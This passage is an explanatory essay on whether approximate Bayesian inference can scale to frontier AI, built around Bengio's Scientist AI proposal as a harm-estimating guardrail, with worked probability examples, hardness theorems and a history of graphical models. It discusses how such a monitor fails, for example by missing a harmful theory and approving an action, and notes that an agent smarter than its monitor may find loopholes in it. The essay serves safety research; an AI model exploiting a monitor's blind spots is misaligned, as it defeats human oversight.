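# Can Approximate Bayesian Inference Scale to Frontier AI?

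## What a Bayesian Scientist AI would have to compute

Bayesian inference considers several explanations and weighs each by how plausible it was before the evidence and how probable it makes that evidence. Scientist AI is a proposed general AI system based on this method. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains data with theories, answers questions with probabilities, and has no goals of its own. The paper proposes using it to help scientists and as a guardrail that estimates how much harm another AI system's next action could do and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the paper's lead author, founded the non-profit LawZero to pursue the idea.

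The main objection to the proposal on grounds of capability is the amount of computation it would need. For any rich set of explanations, the probabilities that Bayesian inference defines take far too much computation to calculate exactly. A Scientist AI would have to approximate them with a neural network, and an approximation that uses little computation may make errors where they are dangerous or fall behind frontier AI, the largest and most capable models of the day. Frontier models learn mostly by end-to-end training, which fits one network directly from inputs to outputs with no separate explicit model of the world. The strength of the objection depends on what the Bayesian system would have to compute.

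### Two theories and one action

Suppose that only two theories, A and B, could explain some data, and someone wants to know whether a proposed action would do harm.

The *prior* is a theory's probability before the data come in, here 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a blog post that predates the 2025 paper, Bengio suggests basing priors on length. A theory that needs L bits to write down gets a prior proportional to 2 to the power −L, so every extra bit halves it. Under that rule, A is two bits shorter than B, because its prior is four times as large.

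The *likelihood* is the probability of the data if the theory is true, which is 0.01 under A and 0.04 under B. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by its likelihood, giving 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for A and 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 for B, and then divides each product by their sum, 0.016. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each theory after the data. It is 0.5 for both theories because the data are four times as probable under B, which exactly offsets A's four times larger prior.

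Most theories have unknown parameters, so their likelihood is an average over the possible values of those parameters. Say B contains a constant that is equally likely to be high or low, and the data have probability 0.07 if it is high and 0.01 if it is low. The *marginal likelihood* of B, also called its evidence, is 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.01, which is the 0.04 above.

Now for the action. Under A the probability of harm is 0; under B it is 0.6. The *posterior predictive* averages these answers with the posterior weights:

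P(harm | data) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

Neither theory gives 0.3 on its own. A learner that settles on one theory has to answer 0 or 0.6, and since the theories tie, the choice is arbitrary. If it settled on A, a guardrail that blocks anything above 0.1 would allow the action. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues claim that avoiding this failure is a safety advantage of the Bayesian approach, because ordinary training objectives do not penalise a network for putting all its belief in one of several equally good explanations.

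The 0.3 mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The 0.6 under B reflects chance in the outcome, which would remain even if B were known to be true. The even split between A and B is *epistemic uncertainty*, which more data would reduce. Another observation with probability 0.1 under A and 0.4 under B would raise the posterior probability of B to 0.8 and the probability of harm to 0.48.

### Why the exact answer is out of reach

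With two theories, the calculation takes a few multiplications. But real questions leave many relevant facts unstated, and Bayesian inference has to average over every combination of their possible values, which is called marginalization. The 2025 paper's example is wet grass. The probability of wet grass given rain is easy to estimate, but estimating the probability of rain given wet grass requires considering snow, sleet, and whether somebody left the sprinkler on. With 40 unobserved yes/no statements, there are 2 to the power 40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A machine that evaluates a billion per second would need about 18 minutes for a single query. With 80 statements, it would need about 38 million years.

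Structure can shorten the sum. If each of the 40 statements depends only on the one before it, a program can sum them out one at a time, in about 40 steps. But the statements may not have such a structure, and hardness theorems make it very unlikely that any method is fast in every case.

The system would also have to handle far more than 80 statements. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described its variables as every property of the world that a little natural language can express, a number that grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. A short theory can also require a long computation. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, yet perfect play is infeasible. The equations of quantum physics are compact, but nobody can use them directly to predict the behaviour of a large molecule. Bengio and colleagues see this gap as an advantage,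 because identifying a compact theory should take relatively few observations, after which the system can generate its own training examples. By this argument, the main difficulty is computation rather than data, and the objection is about computation.

### How to approximate a posterior

Sampling avoids the full sum. If a program can draw theories in proportion to their posterior probability, it can average the predictions of the ones it drew. In the example, each draw contributes 0 or 0.6 with equal chance, so 100 draws give 0.3 with a typical error of 0.03. The error depends on the number of draws and the spread of the predictions, not on the number of theories. Drawing from the right distribution is still hard.

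*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) samples from the posterior by a random walk. In the simplest version, the program proposes a small change to the current theory and compares prior times likelihood before and after. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a worsening with probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. The sum that is hard to compute (0.016 in the example) cancels out of this ratio, so the program doesn't need it. In the long run, the walk visits each theory in proportion to its posterior, but this can take a very long time. If two families of good explanations, called *modes*, have only bad theories between them, the walk can stay in one of them for an impractically long time. The 2025 paper gives this as a reason to look for another method.

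*KL divergence* measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. It averages the logarithm of their ratio under whichever distribution is in the numerator, so its value depends on their order. If the true posterior gives A and B 0.5 each and an approximation gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.64 nats when averaged under the approximation and 1.61 when averaged under the true posterior. As the approximation's probability for B shrinks to zero, the first value levels off at 0.69, while the second grows without limit.

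*Variational inference* replaces the sum with a search for the distribution closest to the posterior within a manageable family. Practitioners usually minimise the KL divergence averaged under the approximation, because they can do so without knowing the normalizing sum. By the arithmetic above, this divergence is at most 0.69 nats when the approximation drops theory B altogether.

An MCMC run or a variational fit serves one problem and must be repeated from scratch for the next. *Amortized inference* trains one network to output approximate posteriors for any query, so most of the computation happens during training. The 2025 paper builds on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which assemble an object such as a causal theory piece by piece and learn to produce each object with probability proportional to a score. If the score is the prior times the likelihood, a network that reaches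 zero training loss samples from the exact posterior. Because any theory the network produces can be scored, Bengio and colleagues argue that only computation, not data, limits this training. They also concede that researchers had so far tried these methods only on narrow domains, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than those of frontier systems.

A predictor has good *calibration* if events it assigns probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, 30% of the actions it assigns a 0.3 probability of harm should do harm. A predictor that always gives the overall base rate is well calibrated, but a guardrail built on it would be useless because it would rate every action as equally risky.

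*Coverage*, the corresponding test for ranges, is the share of cases in which a stated credible region contains the true value. A method whose 90% regions contain the true value 60% of the time is overconfident. An exact posterior's regions have the stated coverage on average over cases drawn from its own prior, so when a method fails on such simulated cases, the approximation is at fault.

### The design in 2025 and in 2026

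The system in the 2025 paper has two components. A world model generates theories in the form of causal graphs, which link logical statements as causes and effects, and must approximate the posterior over theories. An inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, so it must approximate the posterior predictive. The world model learns from real observations, while the inference machine can learn largely from synthetic cases that the world model generates, much as the program AlphaGo learned Go from games produced by the rules.

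The two components depend on each other more than this division suggests. To weigh a theory, the system needs the likelihood of the data under it, which requires another marginalization, and Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate it with the inference machine. The estimate will then tend to be too low for theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. They welcome this effect and use it to explain why scientists use chemistry and biology alongside quantum physics. But the resulting posterior favors theories the system can compute with, so it may differ from the one Bayes' rule defines.

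*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) centres on a single network, the Predictor. Given a context and a statement, the Predictor returns the probability that the statement is true, and its target is the posterior given a fixed dataset. A statement is a sentence of natural language, mathematics or code that is either true or false. The dataset keeps measurements, program outputs and proofs separate from everything else, which enters only as a record that somebody said it. Whether the speaker was right is a *latent* statement, which means the data do not show its truth directly and the Predictor has to estimate it.

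The other component, the Explainer, learns to propose latent statements relevant to a query, and the Predictor supplies their probabilities. For the action above, the Explainer might propose "theory B is true". The Predictor assigns this a probability of 0.5 and puts the probability of harm at 0.6 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the average is again 0.3. The Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer, but an imperfectly trained network might then return 0.1. A fully trained Predictor would give the same answer both ways. *Latent Coherence* (2026) makes this point, then tests whether today's language models, which have had no such training, already give matching answers.

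So the Predictor must approximate the posterior on an enormous family of queries, many of them about things nobody will ever observe. The Explainer's task is easier in one respect. It supplies a *proposal distribution*, which generates candidate hypotheses for something else to weigh and need not match the posterior. But it must still propose the explanations that matter, since averaging cannot recover a theory B that was never proposed.

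The 2026 paper requires a training objective that falls to zero only when the Predictor equals the posterior on every query. Bengio and colleagues call this an engineering requirement and say that they have not tested whether current training procedures meet it. They also argue that the design loses nothing essential compared with a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text, because one can recover next-word probabilities by asking the Predictor about statements that each cover all continuations beginning with a given word. Neither version, in its full form, starts from an existing language model, so a Scientist AI could not inherit capability that other developers have already paid for.

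### Why safety needs a good approximation

Bengio's early post sorts the errors of an approximate posterior by how dangerous they are. If the system includes a false theory that predicts harm, it rejects some harmless actions and becomes less useful. If it has the right theories but slightly wrong weights, say 0.45 for B instead of the posterior's 0.5, the harm estimate falls from 0.3 to 0.27, which a safety margin can cover. If it misses B, the estimate is 0 and the guardrail approves the action. Drawing more samples from the same network will not reveal the mistake, because the network hardly ever generates the missing theory.

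The 2026 paper calls avoiding such failures *epistemic caution*. At a level of 0.2, the Predictor fails on a query if it answers below 0.1 when the posterior is above 0.2, or makes the mirror-image error near 1. Missing B is such a failure. Bengio and colleagues prove that failures become vanishingly rare as training compute grows, but the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it will meet. It therefore shows that an accurate Predictor is cautious, without giving a separate reason to expect the Predictor to be accurate.

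Bengio and colleagues' central safety theorem does not assume that training converges. It bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor at any stage. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can raise that share. They argue that the bound is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are rare and which training does not reward. But the guarantee does not cover harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or compute, such as overlooking one explanation when assessing a dangerous action.

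To handle these errors, they rely on safety margins and on withholding an answer when uncertainty is large. Margins work only if someone can bound the error. For example, with a harm threshold of 0.1 and an error of at most 0.04, the guardrail can approve only actions rated below 0.06, and if the error can reach 0.1, it can approve nothing. The 2025 paper calls the part of the error that more computation would remove *computational uncertainty*, and the 2026 paper leaves measuring it to future work.

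### Four positions

Sceptics argue that posterior inference cannot keep up with end-to-end training, because it is intractable in general and yields less capability for the same compute. Defenders of the amortized design reply that a network can learn to approximate the posterior with about as much compute as ordinary training. Others argue that ordinary networks already approximate Bayesian prediction as a by-product of learning to predict well, so separate Bayesian machinery would add little. Advocates of a hybrid would have language models propose theories and then weigh those theories by explicit calculation with Bayes' rule.

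## The case that posterior inference cannot keep up

The sceptics' case starts from theorems about Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table for each variable that gives its probability under every setting of its direct causes. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing an exact probability in such a network is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method is "fast" if its running time grows like a power of the problem's size, whereas the sums in the previous section grow exponentially. Almost all computer scientists expect that no fast method for NP-hard problems exists, though nobody has proved this.

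### A logic puzzle disguised as a probability

Cooper's proof turns a logic puzzle called satisfiability into a question about probabilities. The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of some yes/no variables meets a list of conditions. For example, the variables might be x, y and z, and the conditions "x or y" and "z or not x". The network represents each variable as a fair coin. It also has a node for each condition, which is true exactly when the condition holds, and a final node F, which is true when every condition holds. Four of the eight coin settings meet both conditions, so the probability of F is 4/8.

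With n variables, the probability of F is the number of solutions divided by 2 to the power n. Anyone who can compute it can see whether it is above zero, and has therefore solved the puzzle. The network is hardly bigger than the list of conditions, so the translation costs almost nothing. (Cooper used three variables in each condition, because puzzles with two are easy.)

The probability of F gives the number of solutions as well as whether any exist, and counting solutions is harder than finding one. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is as hard as any problem of counting solutions. If no condition contains a "not", finding a solution is trivial because setting every variable to true always works. Roth proved that even in this case, counting the solutions is intractable, and so is roughly estimating their number.

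A Scientist AI needs only approximate answers, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too. Suppose a fast program could estimate any conditional probability with an error below one half. We could use it to solve a logic puzzle F that has at least one solution, starting by estimating the probability that a variable x is true given that F is satisfied. If x is true in every solution, the probability is 1 and the estimate must exceed one half. If x is false in every solution, the estimate must be below one half. So if we set x to true when the estimate exceeds one half and to false otherwise, at least one solution always remains. We can then fix x and repeat this for each remaining variable. A puzzle with 40 variables would take 40 estimates, whereas trying every setting would take about a trillion steps. Always answering 0.5 already keeps the error to at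 most one half, so no fast method can be guaranteed to do better on every network unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly.

The same construction applies to a guardrail. Suppose an alarm sounds if a sensor fails, which has a probability of 1 in 2^80, or if a hidden combination of 40 yes/no facts makes an action harmful. If no combination does, the probability of harm given the alarm is 0. If even one does, it has a probability of 1 in 2^40, which is far higher than that of a sensor failure, so harm is almost certain given the alarm. To approve the action in the first case and block it in the second, the guardrail has to solve the puzzle of whether a harmful combination exists.

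It could still be safe by blocking both, which would satisfy Bengio and colleagues' requirement of epistemic caution, since an answer of 0.5 is never a confident error. The theorems are therefore a more direct problem for a Bayesian guardrail's usefulness than for its safety, as long as the system does not give confident answers to questions it cannot work out.

Training a network in advance to do the inference does not avoid the problem either. If a network of moderate size could answer every query of this kind correctly, however long its training took, then small circuits would exist for every problem in NP. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that much of the accepted ranking of problems by difficulty would then collapse, and few theorists believe that it does.

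### What worst-case hardness leaves open

All these results concern the hardest networks that anyone can construct. In 1988, Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a method whose running time is exponential only in the size of the largest group of variables it must consider together, which is closely related to the network's treewidth. For a chain, like the 40 linked statements in the previous section, that group has two members. Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag showed in 2010 that low treewidth is also close to necessary for fast inference, under an assumption somewhat stronger than the usual one. A method that is fast when treewidth is high would therefore have to use the numbers in the probability tables, not only the shape of the network.

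In 1997, Dagum and Luby gave a fast randomised approximation for networks in which no probability is too close to 0 or 1 and few variables are observed. Their earlier hardness proof relies on probability tables full of zeros and ones. A Scientist AI would meet many such tables when reasoning about mathematics and program code. It would meet fewer in medicine, but there it would usually have many observed variables.

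Satisfiability is a reason not to read too much into the theorems. Engineers routinely check chip designs by using satisfiability solvers on puzzles with millions of variables, which is possible because those puzzles have structure. Even among random puzzles with three variables per condition, the hard ones cluster near a ratio of about 4.3 conditions per variable, and solutions are easy to find well below that ratio.

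The theorems are also weaker as an argument for end-to-end training because training neural networks is hard in the worst case too. Around the same time as Cooper's result, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding weights that fit a training set is NP-complete even for a network with only three nodes, yet people now train networks with billions of weights. Other inference problems are hard for every system, so they don't put a Bayesian one at a disadvantage. For example, the posterior over a password given its scrambled form in a database is well defined, but no frontier model can compute it. A related cryptographic construction makes posterior sampling hard for diffusion models.

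The two kinds of system still differ in what they have to do. A language model trained to predict text can give a vague answer to a hard question, and training penalises it only to the extent that the next word was predictable from the preceding text. The Predictor has to match the posterior on every query, and the theorems show that for some queries it will not do so at any practical size. Bengio answers that a network can exploit regularities in the inference task and so generalise across exponentially many hypotheses, which MCMC does not do. Whether real questions have enough regularity for this is an empirical question that complexity theory does not settle.

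### If it paid, people would use it

The sceptics' empirical argument is that researchers have had Bayesian methods for decades and mostly don't use them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, made this argument in 2024 in the comments on *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, Matt MacDermott's LessWrong repost of Bengio's essay. Greenblatt compared the proposal with an ensemble, a handful of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting points, and argued that the ensemble's members amount to a small sample from the posterior. If a better approximation improved much on that, he asked, "why wouldn't Bayesian ML already be relatively widely used?"

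MacDermott, who later wrote a paper with Bengio, replied that people avoid Bayesian machine learning because it is intractable, so Bengio would have to make it competitive. He added that with a tractable posterior, a developer could choose how probable a harmful theory must be before the system takes it into account, and vary that threshold with the situation.

Greenblatt did not accept that people avoid Bayesian inference because it is intractable. Inference over a whole large network takes a lot of compute, but inference over a small classifier on top of one takes little. The simplest such classifier is logistic regression on the network's internal activations, for which the posterior is easy to approximate, and he thought a two-layer network with 512 units per layer was also feasible. He expected this approach to capture nearly all the benefit of Bayesian inference. He reasoned that people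 would already be using it if the benefit were large, and concluded that ensembles probably work well enough.

A small ensemble will often miss unlikely theories that predict harm, even if its members are fair draws from the posterior. If theories with a combined posterior probability of 5% predict harm, five draws will all miss them 77% of the time. If all five members predict that an action is safe, a developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only that more than 45% of the posterior predicts harm. Getting that figure down to 1% takes 299 members. Greenblatt granted that an ensemble of N models cannot bound probabilities much below 1 in N, but argued that such small probabilities are useless anyway. The hypothesis "there is harm whenever a human would not understand what is going on" will always keep some posterior weight, so a guardrail that reacted to every unlikely theory would block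 everything.

This reply works for thresholds around one in a million but is less convincing around one in a hundred. A guardrail for serious harm would probably have to operate around one in a hundred, and a five-member ensemble is too small to estimate probabilities that low.

Lawrence Chan, who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley until 2021, recalled in the thread, without giving figures, that Adam Gleave had tried putting a small Bayesian classifier on top of one of DeepMind's large language models that summer. It did not improve on ensembling for the tasks Gleave considered. The best methods Chan knew of when he left the centre were to ask the most capable language model for its uncertainty directly, or to average about four strong models. Gleave and Geoffrey Irving published a related experiment in 2022, on models that predict which of two texts a person will prefer.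 Their ensembles gave well-calibrated average predictions, but disagreement between the members was only weakly related to their errors, and using it to choose new training examples did no better than choosing at random. They suggested that the members were too alike because all had started from the same pretrained model. This is evidence against using ensembles as a substitute for the posterior, and the small Bayesian classifier has the same limitation because it also relies on one pretrained network.

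In a second exchange that year, Greenblatt commented under *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post about a related research programme, that the Bayesian part of Bengio's agenda adds little value. Joar Skalse, one of the researchers behind that programme, argued in reply that the main attraction of Bayesian methods is how they behave on inputs unlike the training data. An ordinary network that settles on one of several patterns may, for example, learn to tell night from day when its designers wanted it to tell one type of tank from another. Skalse thought ensembles of about five networks had not helped much with this.

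Greenblatt answered that a posterior would contain the same mistake. If the prior is whatever a randomly initialised network tends to learn, many of the networks with high posterior probability will also detect daylight. If some other prior avoids the problem, developers can train an ordinary network with a penalty that imitates that prior. Skalse agreed that with such a prior a Bayesian learner would in the limit behave like a very large ensemble, and argued only that an explicit Bayesian method might achieve this with far fewer resources. He also denied that weighing a million models leads to paralysis, since a person who imagines a random building gives almost no probability to any particular floor plan but is still nearly certain that it has a door. He did not claim that the benefits had been demonstrated, and said he had been very sceptical until he talked to Bengio.

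Some people inside the field have reached the same conclusion as the sceptics. Marius Hobbhahn, who trained in Bayesian machine learning before moving to AI safety, wrote in *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety* that he was no longer very optimistic about the approach and that under 1% of alignment researchers should work on it. One participant in the LessWrong dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* declared an absolute victory for the non-Bayesian side, arguing that Bayesian machine learning needs far more computation than mainstream methods for the same or worse results. A Bayesian researcher who answered Hobbhahn's earlier question, *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?*, conceded that the approach has little to offer deep learning at present, but kept working on it because they expected this to change.

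The strongest answer to the argument from disuse is that it wrongly counts ensembles as non-Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, a post from Andrew Gordon Wilson's group at New York University, argues that ensembles often come closer to the exact Bayesian average than many methods called Bayesian. If so, the success of ensembles is evidence for averaging over explanations, and the methods that failed were poor approximations. Greenblatt could accept all of this, since he claims that the low-compute approximation is already good enough.

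But almost all of this record concerns posteriors over a network's weights. Scientist AI is supposed to approximate a posterior over theories and statements. Nobody has tried that at scale, so its lack of use is little evidence that it would fail. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which MacDermott wrote with Bengio and others, assumes a system that can already infer the posterior. When he introduced the paper, MacDermott agreed that obtaining such a system is the hard part.

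Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the commercial version of the argument to Bengio in April 2026. Bengio had suggested that a Scientist AI might be more capable than its rivals. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, the leading companies would be spending money on the idea. Bengio replied that the companies did not really understand his proposal, which was partly his fault because he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said that competition keeps them focused on small changes to the current recipe. A different recipe would require people and new code as well as money.

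Both explanations are plausible, but the first will become weaker now that the 2026 paper on the Predictor has set out the mathematics. Continued indifference will be stronger evidence against the method. The second explanation could apply to any neglected idea, good or bad. One test of it comes from Wiblin's point that a company that is falling behind has little to lose from betting on an unusual method. Neither he nor Bengio could name a company likely to make that bet.

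### How networks displaced graphical models

Sceptics can also point out that neural networks have already replaced explicit probability models in several areas of AI. Graphical models, the family that includes Bayesian networks, dominated those areas until the early 2010s, when networks trained to map inputs to outputs took over. The reasons differed by area, and only some apply to a Scientist AI.

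The standard tool in speech recognition was the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly pieces of phonemes, that each emit a short slice of sound. From the 1980s until about 2010, most recognisers described those sounds with mixtures of bell curves. In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu replaced the bell curves with a deep network and kept the chain. On recorded telephone conversations, the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5% with the same 309 hours of training speech. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues reported in 2012 that the older design needed about 2,000 hours to do as well.

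The chain stayed in use for several more years. In 2015 Google's Listen, Attend and Spell, a single network that went from sound to letters, got 14.1% of words wrong on voice searches, while the best hybrid of network and chain got 8.0% wrong. By the end of 2017 a Google team had reduced the error rate to 5.6% with an improved version, against 6.7% for the best conventional system.

The hidden Markov model lost because its assumptions were wrong. It treats each slice of sound as independent of its neighbours once the state is known, which is not true of real speech, and it models the sounds with bell curves, which fit them badly. Intractable inference played no part, because the states form a chain and a program can sum over every path through them exactly and quickly.

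The part-based models that led object detection around 2010 are a similar case. They describe an object such as a bicycle as an overall template with movable parts, and an exact search for the best arrangement of the parts takes little compute. On the 2007 edition of the PASCAL VOC benchmark, they reached a mean average precision (a score out of 100 that rewards finding every object without false alarms) of 33.7. In 2014 Ross Girshick and colleagues reached 58.5 with a convolutional network that had first learned to classify a much larger collection of photographs. The hand-made structure limited the part-based models here too, and so did their hand-designed image features, which more data could not improve.

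Conditional random fields are closer to the sceptics' point, because inference in them is hard. Vision researchers used them to label every pixel of an image while encouraging nearby pixels to agree. In 2011 Philipp Krähenbühl and Vladlen Koltun used a variational approximation for inference in a version that links every pair of pixels. It took 0.2 seconds on an image for which MCMC had taken 36 hours. Google's DeepLab systems then ran this model on a network's output as a finishing step. It added about four points to the standard accuracy score in the first DeepLab, in 2014, but little more than one in the second. The third, in 2017, left it out and still did considerably better than its predecessors. The approximation was fast enough by then, but the network had learned most of what the random field was meant to add.

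Inference caused the most trouble where training depended on it. To fit a model with hidden variables, a learner must estimate those variables for each example, adjust the model, and then estimate them again after every adjustment. IBM's translation models of the early 1990s had a hidden alignment between the words of a sentence and those of its translation. For the richer models in that series, summing over all alignments was infeasible, so training summed over only a small neighbourhood of good ones. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced an attention mechanism for translation. It computes a weighted average over the source words in one step, and ordinary training can adjust the weights. Two years later Google reported that its neural system made 60% fewer errors on average than its phrase-based one when people compared translations of isolated simple sentences.

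Topic models, which explain a document as a mixture of hidden themes, need the same repeated estimation for each document. They also learn themes that many tasks do not require. Andrew Maas and colleagues found in 2011 that topic features correctly identified whether a film review was favourable 67.4% of the time, against 88.9% for word counts combined with word vectors trained partly on the ratings. The comparison is a little unfair, since the topic model was not trained on ratings. But learning from the target is the general advantage of end-to-end training, which devotes a model's capacity to the quantity that matters for the task.

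Hardware is another possible cause. Graphics processors are good at multiplying large blocks of numbers, while a random walk takes its steps one after another and message-passing on an irregular graph jumps around in memory. In 2020, Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for the way some research ideas win because they suit the available chips. But at least one family of graphical models ran well on graphics processors. In 2009, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng used them to train deep belief networks, which are stacks of simple graphical models called Boltzmann machines, up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core conventional chip. Training a model with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. Researchers still dropped these models a few years later. Training a Boltzmann machine properly requires samples from the model itself at every step, and the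 random walks that supply them get stuck in one mode as the model improves. Once better activation functions and more labelled data made plain end-to-end training work, researchers no longer needed to train Boltzmann machines first.

Of these causes, approximate inference inside the training loop is the most serious for a Scientist AI, which must estimate unobserved statements throughout training. Mistaken hand-made structure is a greater risk for the 2025 design, which uses causal graphs, than for the 2026 design, in which a single network takes ordinary sentences as input. Hardware is hardly a problem for either design, because both would train large neural networks on the usual chips.

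### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general lesson from histories like these. Researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a domain into a system, which helps at first and pleases them, but a general method that can use more and more computation later overtakes that system. Sutton named search and learning as two such methods and attributed their success to the falling cost of computing. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

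Sutton's account of speech recognition makes it hard to read the essay as an argument against probabilistic methods. He lists the hidden Markov model as an early winner because in the 1970s it was the general method, and it beat systems that encoded expert knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Forty years later, it relied more on hand-made assumptions than deep networks did. Sutton objects to built-in knowledge, and a posterior over a very general space of theories, approximated by a large network, has fairly little of it. More computation also improves the approximation without any new data, which is the property Sutton admired in search.

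The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that progress still depends on human ingenuity. Convolutional networks succeeded in vision partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the image, and people still design the architectures and choose the training data. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher with a long record in Bayesian methods, objected that data matters as much as computation. He agreed that a flexible model wins when there is plenty of data in a narrow domain, but argued that a model of how the data came about helps when data is scarce or the system must work outside the conditions it was trained in. Forecasting the harm of an action that nobody has ever taken is one such case.

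Large language models are now the usual example of the lesson, although Sutton has doubted that they are a good one, since they take so much of their knowledge from human writing. Their record still supports the sceptics on one practical point, which is that a Bayesian system has to keep pace with a general method that companies already supply with large amounts of computation, rather than beat the hidden Markov models of 2010. The lesson gives the Bayesian system no advantage unless its own inference improves with scale about as quickly.

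### Where the probabilistic model survived

Some probabilistic models continued to do well during the same period, and the most successful of them use a neural network for inference. The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, trains one network to generate data from hidden variables and another to infer the hidden variables from the data. With the second network, the model avoids the separate estimation for each example that slowed down topic models.

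Diffusion models went further, and they now underlie many image generators. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed them in 2015 as models with a long chain of hidden variables. Each link is the previous image with a little more random noise, until only noise is left. To generate an image, a network runs the chain backwards. It learns to do this by predicting the clean image from a noisy one, with a penalty equal to the squared error.

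The guess that minimises squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their posterior probability. Suppose that a pixel is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the noisy value is 1.5, it is e times (about 2.7 times) as probable under a clean value of 1 as under 0. The posterior probability of 1 is then 0.73, which is also the best guess. A perfectly trained network returns that number in one pass, without summing over images. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI showed in 2021 that such models could beat the best adversarial networks. On ImageNet photographs they scored 4.59 on a measure of distance from real images, against 6.95 for the best adversarial network. Another method of this type that has survived is to train a network on millions of simulated tables so that it can make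 Bayesian predictions on small tables of data.

These cases encourage defenders of amortized inference, but diffusion models had an easier problem. Their designers chose the noise process, so they can add noise to any real photograph and train the network on a question whose right answer they already know. Most of the statements a Scientist AI would have to judge, such as whether a witness was right or theory B is true, have no such supply of real answers. Synthetic cases from its own world model can be no better than the theories that model contains.

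## The case that amortized inference costs about as much as ordinary training

Bengio argues that a Scientist AI would do its approximate inference inside an ordinary neural network, so training it would cost about as much as training a language model does now. In his April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he would train whatever large network works best using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a network's weights slightly after each batch of examples. Only the training objective and the processing of the data would change. "I don't expect the cost to be really significantly different," he said, though he added that somebody still has to pay to try the method and scale it up.

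He argued that a Scientist AI would benefit from work that companies are already doing. The training objective does not depend on the network's design, so improvements in memory or in learning after training would carry over. He also said that the training is more like pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, than reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. Frontier developers pay for both, but a Scientist AI would skip reinforcement learning and learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next.

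Bengio agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that using a Scientist AI to monitor an existing agent would roughly double the compute, because a developer would have to build two equally capable models. But he said that companies already use this much compute when their monitor is a full-scale language model. He thought a guardrail could need less because it specialises in predicting harm. He also warned that an agent smarter than its monitor may find loopholes in it, so it is unclear how much compute a developer could safely save by making the guardrail smaller.

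### Recovering a language model from the Predictor

The 2026 paper supports the cost claim with Claim 4.9, the argument from the first section that one can recover next-word probabilities by querying the Predictor. If a news report begins "The bridge is", the Predictor might give a probability of 0.4 to the statement that the author's next word is "closed", 0.3 to the statement that it is "open", and so on through the vocabulary. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a Predictor that succeeds at its objective retains the information a language model needs, and can do so with the same architectures, dataset and compute as a language model.

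The argument is sound about information, because the processed data contain the original text plus labels for who wrote it and when, but its conclusion about compute doesn't follow. Next-word prediction is only part of the Predictor's task, so a Predictor that matches a language model on text and also estimates the truth of unobserved statements should need more compute, unless the extra work makes it better at predicting text. Bengio expects that it will. He told 80,000 Hours that a model that learns causal mechanisms generalises better when circumstances change, and that he would expect a Scientist AI to be the more capable system given equal data and compute. Nobody has tested this on a system of the proposed type.

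Answering yes/no questions also adds some overhead. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) computes all their probabilities in one pass through the network. The Predictor judges only one statement per query, so it needs 17 queries to pick a token, each halving the remaining vocabulary. Engineers could reduce this overhead by building a network that judges many statements at once, so it is a minor problem.

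In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that exact inference is intractable. They say that their accuracy guarantees, like many in learning theory, hold in the limit of enough data and compute. For a finite system, they rely on averaging over the Explainer's proposals, and on safety margins and abstention for the remaining error. This explains how a user could tolerate an approximate answer, but not how much compute a good one needs. Their convergence assumption gives no rate, so it would hold whether the Predictor needed twice the compute of a language model or a billion times as much.

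### Learning Bayes' rule from simulated cases

The best argument that amortized inference needs about as much compute as ordinary training comes from a property of the usual training loss. Suppose a program simulates worlds by drawing a theory from the prior, using the theory to generate data, and then generating a question and its answer. A network is given the data and the question, and it assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right one. Language models are trained with the same loss.

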